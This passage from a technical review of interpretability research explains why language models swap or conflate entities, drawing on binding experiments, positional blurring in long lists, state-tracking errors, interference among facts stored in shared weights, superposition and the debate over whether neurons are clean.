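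The training data probably affects which method a network learns. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so no particular word could reveal the answer. They then edited the networks' internal tags and counted how often the answer switched to the other attribute. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it switched 23% of the time, but with larger vocabularies it switched nearly every time.

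A network without attention also reached 100%. Attention may make binding easier to learn, but Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the network's design. They used networks far smaller than a language model and don't yet know how the one without attention performs binding.

### Confusion by order rather than likeness

If tags contain no content, models should confuse entities in a prompt because of where they appear, not because they are alike. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads compare the tags. In that case, the score for attribute $j$ when the question is about entity $k$ would be roughly

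$$\text{score}(k,j) \approx b_E(k)^{\top} M\, b_A(j)$$

where the matrix $M$ represents how the heads make the comparison. The content terms $f_E$ and $f_A$ don't appear. A model that reads a list of scientists and their hotel rooms should therefore be no more likely to swap Einstein's room with Fermi's than with Darwin's, if the order is the same. It should be more likely to swap the rooms of two people who are next to each other in the list, because their tags are closer together.

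This is the opposite of what we would expect for stored facts, where similar entities match many of the same keys. The low error rates in Scientist QA when the prompt supplied both profiles are consistent with this difference. But a prompt with only two profiles is an easy test of binding, so these results don't show that similarity has no effect.

Similar names could still confuse the model at one step. Before it can use Bob's tag, it has to match the "Bob" in the question to the "Bob" in the text, and it can only do that by name. If the prompt describes two people called Dick Hanley, the name in the question fits both tags. Names such as "Slovakia" and "Slovenia" might cause a weaker version of this problem. The experiments on tags and order don't test this, because they used short names or single letters that were easy to tell apart.

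The prediction also assumes that models rely mainly on order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this holds for short lists, but that in longer ones the order signal becomes unreliable and models also use the words themselves to retrieve answers. A good test would therefore vary the order of the names separately from how similar they are, with similar names far apart in some lists and next to each other in others.

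## Why do entities in a prompt get swapped?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how much models rely on order in lists of up to 20 clauses, each linking two or three items. Order worked well at the ends of a list but poorly in the middle, where models also relied on two other signals. The study covered nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two did ten, on subjects such as who played which instrument.

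### Three ways to find the answer

Suppose a prompt says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The model could find "tea" in three ways:

- *Positional*: Tim is in the fourth clause, so retrieve the food or drink in the fourth clause.
- *Lexical*: retrieve whatever goes with the word "Tim".
- *Reflexive*: follow a pointer that leads directly to "tea".

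The model needs the reflexive method for the reverse question, "Who loves tea?" A token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Tim" can't record that "tea" comes after it. The model has to find "tea", retrieve a pointer to "Tim" there, and then follow it.

All three methods give the same answer to an ordinary question, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They saved the vector at the last token and patched it into the same place in the first prompt. The answer to the first prompt then depends on what the vector carries:

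| Information in the patched vector | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position ("second clause") | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

"Pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied a finished answer. The researchers checked this by repeating the test with an item that didn't occur in the first prompt. If the patch had copied a finished answer, the model would still have given that answer. Instead, it fell back on position, which suggests that the vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the first prompt.

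In lists of 20 clauses, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause. When it pointed to a middle clause, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from the smallest Gemma model. The model then relied mainly on the lexical signal if the answer was the last item in its clause, on the reflexive signal if it was the first, and on both if it was in between.

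Many of the other answers in the middle of the list matched none of the three predictions, but they were usually close to the position in the patched vector. For example, a vector that pointed to the tenth clause might produce the item from the ninth or eleventh.

### How position blurs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in a formula for the score of the item in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

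Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a normal distribution centred on $i_P$, so neighbouring clauses also get some weight. Its width, $\sigma$, varies along the list and is greatest in the middle. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two signals each add weight to only one clause.

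A calculation with invented widths shows how much this matters. One clause away from the centre, a bell curve has fallen to $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ of its peak:

- With $\sigma = 0.5$, the next clause gets 14% of the peak weight.
- With $\sigma = 2$, it gets 88%.

The wider curve is also a quarter as high, because both curves have the same area under them. If the narrow curve adds 8 points to the correct clause, the wide one adds 2, and the correct clause leads its neighbour by less than a quarter of a point. If the model used position alone, it would be about 79% as likely to give the neighbour's item as the correct one. A lexical peak of 3 points on the correct clause would reduce that to 4%.

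To test the formula, the researchers scored how closely its predictions matched the smallest Gemma model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.95 on average. Using position alone, with all the probability on one clause, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the clauses as equally likely (0.5). Spreading the probability over nearby clauses in a bell curve, still without the other two signals, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from allowing position to be imprecise.

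The patched vectors created a conflict between the three signals, which normally agree. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in their slides on the same work, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, that accuracy stayed above 98% as they added more clauses, even though the models relied less on position. The blurred positional signal therefore seldom causes a wrong answer in these tasks, because another signal usually picks out the right clause. A model would probably swap two entities only if its lexical or reflexive signal were also weak.

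Long texts may create those conditions. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical signal weakened and position became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest this may help explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. But these results come from patched runs, so we can't infer from them how often filler would cause a swap in ordinary use.

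### When two people share a word

A model can swap two entities even in a very short text if both are grammatically linked to the same word. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested this with pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Bob prepares drinks, but a model that hasn't kept the two people apart at the word "food" may well say he prepares food.

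They wrote 400 prompts like this and made each model complete a sentence about one of the people without reasoning first. Open models did poorly. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected by chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B often made mistakes. A model could score even 75% without understanding the sentences, by recording one person correctly at each object and guessing about the other. The most reliable models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Anthropic and Google models in the test.

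Two controls suggest that the shared object causes the difficulty. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which mentions food only once but lets the model record each person's role at that person's name.

Bogdan and Lindsey had expected to use these sentences to study how models store two links at one token, but the open models failed to understand them. However, the researchers had already shown that one token can hold information about two people.

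For that experiment, they gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Every character had one of 15 traits, such as brave or curious, and four sentences that implied the trait without naming it. At the end of each sentence, a probe tried to identify the traits of all the characters described so far. The probe consisted of several linear classifiers and a router that learned which of them to use for each character:

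$$p_e = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^{\top} h\Big)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the vector at the end of the sentence, $W_k$ is the $k$-th classifier, and $\alpha_{e,k}$ is the weight the router gives that classifier for character $e$.

The probe identified 29.7% of the traits with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. One of the classifiers specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. The two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" in largely different ways.

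The model uses the prior-entity slot for some questions but not others. In a list that included "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", patching the vectors for Bob's sentence could change the answer to "Who came after Alice?" Steering the prior-entity slot could also make the model answer that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But when the question was whether anyone was tall, or who was tall, patching the information about Alice in Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The model used the vectors in Alice's own sentence, even though a probe could have found the answer in Bob's.

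This separation might protect the model from a different kind of swap, because if the model used both slots to answer questions about Bob, it could easily describe him as tall. The same limit could explain why models struggle when two people share an object, since one of the links may be stored in a form they can't use for factual questions. Nobody has tested either idea directly. In ordinary use, a model that reasons before answering can avoid the problem by rewriting the sentence as two separate facts.

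### When the prompt changes the facts

Facts often change during a story or conversation, as when someone moves a key to another drawer or a customer corrects an address. Language models don't seem to keep an updated picture of the whole situation, as a careful reader might.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved. They trained probes on the vectors of CodeLlama 13B, a model specialised in programming, at the end of the prompt. For objects that the text had mentioned, the probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether each one was in the box that the question was about, compared with about 50% for guessing. When predicting which of the seven boxes an object was in, if any, their accuracy stayed below 30%, compared with about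 12% for guessing. The model apparently gathers this information only once it reaches the question, and only for the box that the question is about.

If the text says that the jar was in Box 2 and that someone removed it, the model has to avoid naming the jar as part of the box's current contents, even though both sentences link the two. Tang and colleagues found that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object in the removal sentence, which makes the model less likely to name that object later.

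The tag that marks an object as removed doesn't depend on the box. A probe could read the removal more accurately from the vector at the box's number than from the vector at the object's name. But erasing the tag at the number had no effect, while erasing it at the name brought the object back into the answer. The model therefore suppresses a removed object for every box, not just the box it was taken from. This always worked in the original test because no object was ever in two boxes.

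Tang and colleagues predicted that the tag would cause mistakes in three situations, and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how many of those errors the researchers fixed by erasing the tag at the best layer.

| Situation | Model | Object wrongly left out | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | CodeLlama 13B | 84% | 66% |
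| | Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | CodeLlama 13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | CodeLlama 13B | 62% | 24% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 50% |

The prompts with two pills are the clearest cases of conflation. The text removes one pill, and the model treats the other as missing too. The hat is a less convincing example because the instruction makes no sense, and a reader might conclude that the writer meant Box 3. CodeLlama is also weak at this task. After a single change to a box, it listed the exact contents only 12.6% of the time, even when the box wasn't empty, so some of its omissions could have other causes. Still, erasing the tag fixed most errors in the first two situations. It helped CodeLlama much less with the peach, probably because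 the model also has to work out which instruction came last.

Oh and Demberg gave models prompts that place an object in each of three boxes and then swap the contents of two. The models kept the original links between boxes and objects, and applied the swap only when asked about a box. In a Gemma 2 model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

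The old facts stay in place, so they can compete with the new ones. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a variable new values and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the current one. Of the 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and two were other values from the prompt.

Other variables caused more errors in conversations about a user's preferences for meals, music and learning. In one version, the user stated the preference being tested early on and updated a different one within two turns of the question. Qwen then gave an old value of the right preference 16.0% of the time and a value of the other preference 16.5%. When the user mentioned the old value again near the question, old-value errors rose to between 75.5% and 94.5%. Some of those answers may be reasonable, since a person who brings up an old preference could have gone back to it.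 But Qwen still gave the old preference 25.5% of the time when the text made clear that it was no longer current.

Qwen hadn't lost the correct information. When it gave an old value, a probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. Attention had shifted towards the old values, which can win together even if none of them wins individually. Suppose the current value's attention score is 2 points higher than that of each of $k$ old values. Its share of the attention among them is

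$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + k}$$

which is 88% with one old value but only 48% with eight. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors in several model families and left nearly all of the correct answers unchanged.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) also found that wrong answers at first come from close to the latest update, but increasingly come from much earlier ones as updates accumulate. This resembles the blurred positions in long lists, although here the model confuses several values of one item rather than different items.

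Stronger models can track more updates, but they can still fail when the changes depend on each other. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels changing places, and asked what a particular slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though Claude reached its output limit on nine others. Both got all 40 right when the prompt included the final contents. The logs are far more demanding than most conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

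### Are similar names swapped more often?

Similar names could interfere with the lexical signal, which depends on the words themselves, but they would not affect retrieval by order alone. The few relevant experiments suggest that models perform well when part of the name differs.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. Their prompts contained 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and only one record held the answer. They kept the length the same and changed the other 299 records.

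| The other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject, different attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different entities | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Entities with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Sharing a surname did little or no harm, even though those names were by far the most similar. Records in the same format about entities with dissimilar names caused more errors. Only Claude's drop, of 11.1 percentage points, was statistically significant, and its true size is uncertain (confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2 points). Ghaffari and colleagues suggest the first name is enough to identify the right record, whereas identical formats leave fewer clues to tell records apart.

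They also offer a mathematical reason why many plausible records could be a problem. Suppose each wrong record gets a random attention score with standard deviation $\sigma$. The right record has to compete with the highest of these scores rather than the average, and the highest tends to rise as records are added. To keep accuracy constant, the right record's score must grow roughly as

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

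where $N$ is the number of serious competitors. Going from 10 competitors to 300 raises this from about $2.1\sigma$ to $3.4\sigma$. On this account, a similar name matters only if it turns a record into a serious competitor. The experiment with surnames didn't measure attention, so it can't confirm that this is what happened.

A shared surname is also a fairly easy case, because "Maria Lopez" and "David Lopez" have different first names. *ALCUNA* (2023) tested models on names that were harder to tell apart. It created invented entities based on real ones and gave each either a random name or the real entity's name with one character changed. The nearly identical names caused slightly more confusion. In most of the models, similar attributes also made the entities harder to distinguish, although ChatGPT was almost unaffected. These models are now old, and they may have confused the invented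 entity with facts they had learned about the real one, rather than swapping two entities in a prompt.

Similar attributes seem to cause few swaps when a prompt describes just two people. The models that Hu and colleagues tested rarely confused two similar scientists once the prompt included both profiles. Identical names are riskier, as the example of the two pills shows.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether models swap similar names more often than dissimilar ones in the same positions in a list. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues are right about the three signals, models should confuse similar names most often in the middle of a long list, where position is least reliable. A model might mix up the facts about Slovakia and Slovenia if they were the ninth and tenth of 20 countries, but not if one came first and the other last.

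## Why can facts stored in shared weights interfere?

A language model stores its facts about Slovenia and Slovakia in the same weights, unlike a database, where each country's entry can be changed separately. The model's facts can interfere with each other if the layer that holds them receives similar inputs for the two countries. The simplest mathematical model of such a layer, a *linear memory*, is enough to show how one entity's fact can replace another's.

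### A memory with two facts

In a linear memory, each entity has a key $k$, the vector that represents it when it reaches the layer, and each fact has a value $v$, the vector that the layer should write out. (In the earlier formula for an MLP, each neuron had its own key. Here the key belongs to the entity.) To store a set of facts, we multiply each value by its key and add the results together in one matrix:

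$$W = \sum_i s_i\, v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength with which the memory stores fact $i$. To recall a fact about entity $A$, we multiply the matrix by $A$'s key. If the memory holds one fact about $A$ and one about $B$, and both keys have length 1, the result is

$$W k_A = s_A\, v_A + s_B\,(k_B^{\top} k_A)\, v_B$$

The first term is $A$'s value. The second is $B$'s value scaled by the key overlap $k_B^{\top} k_A$, which is 0 if the keys are at right angles and 1 if they are identical.

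Suppose the overlap is 0.4, and the strengths are 1 for $A$ and 3 for $B$. To keep the scores simple, let the two values be at right angles.

| Entity in the question | Score for $A$'s fact | Score for $B$'s fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | $B$'s fact (wrong) |
| $B$ | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 3 | $B$'s fact (right) |

The memory returns $B$'s fact for $A$ but not $A$'s fact for $B$, and with only two facts it can never make both mistakes. If $\rho$ is the overlap, a query for $A$ wrongly returns $B$'s fact when $\rho s_B > s_A$, and a query for $B$ wrongly returns $A$'s fact when $\rho s_A > s_B$. Both conditions could hold only if $\rho^2 > 1$, which is impossible. So any error gives the more weakly stored entity the fact about the more strongly stored one.

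Differences in strength could come from training. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that a single step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can produce a sum of this kind. If the training text stated $B$'s fact three times as often as $A$'s, that step would store $B$'s fact three times as strongly. Further training could shrink the difference by correcting the model's mistakes about $A$, so the strengths in a real model need not be proportional to how often its training text states each fact.

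### Ways to keep the facts apart

An MLP can remove this interference because it applies a nonlinear function to each match. Suppose a layer subtracts 0.5 from every match and sets negative results to zero. $A$'s key matches itself with a strength of 1, which leaves 0.5, while its match of 0.4 with $B$'s key becomes zero. A question about $A$ now retrieves only $A$'s fact, however strongly the memory has stored $B$'s. Any threshold between 0.4 and 1 would work.

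Squaring the overlap also works in this example, because it reduces 0.4 to 0.16 and $B$'s score to 0.48. But neither method is enough if the keys are much more alike. The next table shows $B$'s score as a multiple of $A$'s when the question is about $A$, so the answer is wrong whenever the number is above 1.

| What the layer does with the match | Overlap of 0.4 | Overlap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 1.2 | 2.7 |
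| Squares it | 0.48 | 2.43 |
| Subtracts 0.5, with a minimum of zero | 0 | 2.4 |

At an overlap of 0.9, the layer would need a threshold above 0.85 or would have to raise the overlap to the 11th power. A threshold that high could make the layer miss facts about the correct entity, because an entity's vector varies with wording and context. If a mention of $A$ matched $A$'s stored key at only 0.8, the layer would retrieve nothing.

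Even a linear memory can avoid the error if it stores each fact with an adjusted key. For $A$, this is

$$\tilde{k}_A = \frac{k_A - \rho\, k_B}{1-\rho^2}$$

which matches $k_A$ with a strength of exactly 1 and $k_B$ with a strength of 0. Training could find a solution like this one, so overlapping keys don't make errors inevitable. The adjustment does make recall more fragile, though. The adjusted key has length $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.09 for an overlap of 0.4 but 7.1 for an overlap of 0.99, and any error in the incoming vector can grow by the same factor.

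### How many facts fit

The surest way to prevent interference is to put all the keys at right angles to each other, but a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. A linear memory with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which has a million weights, would then hold at most 1,000 facts.

Nichani and colleagues prove that a linear memory can hold far more facts if the keys and values point in random directions. Its capacity then grows in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Two random keys overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and so do two random values. Each unrelated fact therefore changes a wrong answer's score by about $1/d$. Some of these changes are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and $N$ facts together change the score by about $\sqrt{N}/d$.

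With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, this background noise is about 0.1. The highest of 10,000 wrong answers would score around 0.43 and the right answer about 1, so the memory still recalls facts correctly when it holds ten times as many facts as it has dimensions.

The capacity of an MLP with $m$ neurons grows roughly with $m \times d$, which is again proportional to the number of weights. The proof uses an MLP that approximately raises each key overlap to a power, which makes the many weak matches much weaker. When Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory on an artificial task, the number of facts each memory could hold with 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicts.

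Storing facts without any overlap takes many parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build an MLP memory whose keys are all at right angles to each other, which makes it easier to analyse. It uses three neurons for every possible pairing of a subject and an answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers need three million neurons. They point out that overlapping keys would need far fewer parameters. Some overlap is therefore a sensible way to save space, as long as it stays small.

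### Why similar entities are a harder case

The capacity results of Nichani and colleagues assume that every key is chosen at random, independently of the others. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two such keys is typically within about 0.03 of zero. The keys for Slovakia and Slovenia are probably more similar than that, because a model benefits from representing what the countries have in common.

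One similar entity can interfere more than thousands of unrelated ones. In the memory with 10,000 facts, suppose that $A$ and $B$ have equal strengths and an overlap of 0.9. When the question is about $A$, the right answer scores about 1 and $B$'s fact about 0.9, but the background noise can shift each score by about 0.1. $B$'s fact would then score higher about a quarter of the time. With an overlap of 0.4, it would score higher about one time in 100,000. The memory is far from full, and almost all of its other answers would still be right.

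The linear result also assumes that no two keys share a value. In real facts, keys often share values (thousands of people were born in London, for example), and the capacity of a linear memory can then fall to about $d$.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, extend the theory to keys and values in any arrangement. (A Hebbian memory is one that stores facts by adding up products of values and keys, as above.) They calculate the *margin*, the amount by which the right answer $v_i$ outscores a wrong answer $v_j$:

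$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j)^{\top} v_i\, K(k_i,k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j)^{\top} v_t\, K(k_t,k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

$K$ is the overlap between two keys after the MLP's nonlinear step. In their main design, it is approximately the square of the ordinary overlap. Another fact $t$ reduces the margin if its key matches the question and its value favours the wrong answer over the right one. When the question is about Slovakia, the fact about Slovenia's capital meets both conditions.

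If the keys and values are random, the smallest margin for $F$ facts is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The MLP can therefore store $F$ facts with about $F \log F$ parameters, and no design can improve on that rate. Clustered keys increase the number of parameters needed by the square of a "crowding" penalty, so twice as much crowding requires four times as many parameters. There is a similar penalty for clustered values, and another that applies when the facts with overlapping keys are also the ones whose values are easiest to confuse. Similar entities could easily incur all three, because they tend to have similar attributes as well as similar keys.

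A model can also store a fact but fail to use it because it is too close to a competing fact. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained MLPs into a small transformer and found that an MLP could give the right value for every exact key while the whole transformer still made errors, because attention gave the MLP a slightly noisy version of the key. The transformer recalled only facts with a margin large enough to tolerate this noise, which grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt.

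This might help explain why the models in Scientist QA often recalled a fact about each scientist when asked separately but picked the wrong one in a longer question. If similar scientists have small margins, a short question could retrieve a fact that a longer one doesn't. But the experiment used a one-layer transformer and artificial facts, and the errors in Scientist QA may equally come from failing to compare the facts after recalling them.

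### Superposition

The same shortage of room affects everything a network represents. Researchers call a property that a network tracks, such as "this text is in French", a *feature*, and usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the network's vectors. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

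For example, a network can store two features in a single number if the first makes the number positive and the second makes it negative. It can recover the first by treating negative numbers as zero, and the second by reversing the sign and doing the same. This fails only when both features are active together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, whereas any purely linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

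Superposition is well suited to facts about entities because a model may store facts about millions of entities, but a text mentions only a few of them. A model with 4,096 dimensions can't give each entity a direction at right angles to all the others, but it rarely has to read many of these directions at once.

Keys for similar entities also overlap because the entities share features. Lack of space alone doesn't explain why models confuse *similar* entities. If a model assigned directions arbitrarily, Slovakia's key would be as likely to overlap with the key for a species of beetle as with Slovenia's. A larger model would have more room for separate directions, but it would still represent both countries as European, so part of their overlap would remain.

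### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

Superposition became popular partly as an explanation for *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model on how easy they were to interpret, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

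In late 2026, several studies challenged this picture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how heavily weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

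Cammarata also disputes the evidence that first made superposition convincing. In an image model, the representation of a car seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as though the network had stored it there for later use. Cammarata argues that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that a neuron usually acquires extra meanings by starting to respond to related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

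Other studies reached similar conclusions by examining what neurons do as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

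A model can have clean neurons without having a separate neuron for each fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations from a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But when inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

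### Clean neurons can still have overlapping keys

Two entities represented by combinations of neurons can overlap even when each neuron has one clear meaning. For example, Slovakia might activate five neurons equally: "Central Europe", "Slavic language", "joined the EU in 2004", "uses the euro" and "Slovak". Slovenia might activate the first four and "Slovenian". The two combinations share four of their five neurons, so their overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. In a simple linear memory, a question about Slovakia would then retrieve Slovenia's fact more strongly than Slovakia's if Slovenia's were stored more than 1.25 times as strongly.

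Shi and colleagues point out that, conversely, neurons can look polysemantic even when the features are at right angles. For example, if one feature activates two neurons as $(1, 1)$ and another activates them as $(1, -1)$, both neurons respond to both features, but the overlap between the features is zero. The number of features a neuron responds to is therefore a poor guide to whether two entities' keys overlap.

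*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* suggests how similar entities might come to share neurons. Cammarata found that in image models with less capacity, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things. A language model's neuron for Donald Trump also responded weakly to people connected with him. If neurons in small language models also cover broader concepts, one neuron might cover several obscure politicians from the same country. We would then expect the model to confuse those politicians with each other rather than with unrelated people.

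Sharing a neuron isn't always a problem. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both when the model has to name the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Both answers include "John", so the shared neuron promotes a correct word in each case. Interference causes an error only when the neurons that two entities share promote an answer that is wrong for one of them.

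Overlap could also arise before the MLP. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress features in the residual stream, where space is more limited, but not in the MLP neurons, where the resulting noise would be too harmful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even perfectly identified features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which creates unwanted connections between some of them. On either view, a neuron with a clear meaning could still receive an input in which two entities are partly mixed.

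### From models of memory to trained models

The equations above are exact for the memories they describe. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP, including those in trained language models, can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory, given a suitable measure of overlap and enough examples of its inputs and outputs. But this is only another way of writing the same calculation, so it doesn't show how much a real model's facts interfere. Their capacity results are for MLPs they built themselves and used in single-layer transformers. MLPs trained in the ordinary way needed several times fewer parameters than the best one they built, so training evidently arranges facts better than the equations assume.

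Measurements in trained models support parts of the theory. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found that the squared overlap between representation vectors was inversely proportional to model width in four families of language model. Random vectors would show the same pattern, so this fits the idea that models pack many things into a limited space. But a few pairs can still have very large overlaps despite the overall pattern, and a model is most likely to confuse those pairs.

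*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how much invented place names overlap with real cities inside a model. Names made by combining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to real cities at the model's last layer, compared with 0.45 for random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on many of the combined names also disrupted facts the model had already learned, while training on the random identifiers largely did not.

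Even the random identifiers were much closer to real cities than independent random vectors would be, so the assumption behind the capacity proofs fails here. Some of that similarity may come from what the prompts had in common, such as their wording. Models are also thought to store most facts outside the last layer, so these numbers can't be used directly in the equations as key overlaps.

None of these studies measures the overlap and storage strengths for particular pairs of entities and then checks whether the model confuses them. A one-way error wouldn't be enough to show interference, because a model that couldn't distinguish Slovakia from Slovenia at all would give the same capital for both and so be wrong about only one. A better test would use the relationship between similarity and strength. In the linear memory, $B$'s fact has to be more than $1/\rho$ times as strong as $A$'s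 to displace it, which means 2.5 times at an overlap of 0.4 but only 1.25 times at 0.8. If interference causes the errors, a very well-known entity should be able to displace a moderately similar one, while two entities of nearly equal fame should be confused only if their keys are very close.

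## Do well-known entities displace obscure ones?

Well-known entities sometimes displace obscure ones, but fame alone is a poor guide to which entity a model will wrongly choose. A model that has seen one answer many times may repeat it when a similarly worded question calls for a rarer answer. But when models choose between two similar scientists, they make fewer mistakes if the wrong one is more famous.

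### Common answers and rare exceptions

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named the politician Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The words "North Korea" seem to have outweighed "singer". The researchers call this *knowledge overshadowing*, in which common knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge that shares its wording.

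To rule out false training data as the cause, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. The common and rare examples shared some tokens but had different answers. A later experiment used invented facts in English. In one set, five questions about where an event took place all have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth, about a different event, has the answer "Istanbul". Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Dubai" to the sixth question too.

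Three quantities describe the experiment:

- The *popularity ratio* $P$ is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. It is 5 in the Dubai set and ranged from 2 to 100 overall.
- The *relative length* $L$ is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" does so, and it is one token out of seven, so $L = 7$.
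- The *relative hallucination rate* $R$ is how often the model gives the common answer to rare questions, divided by how often it gives that answer to common ones. If a model says "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai questions and 45% of the Istanbul questions, $R$ is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues found that $R$ rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio:

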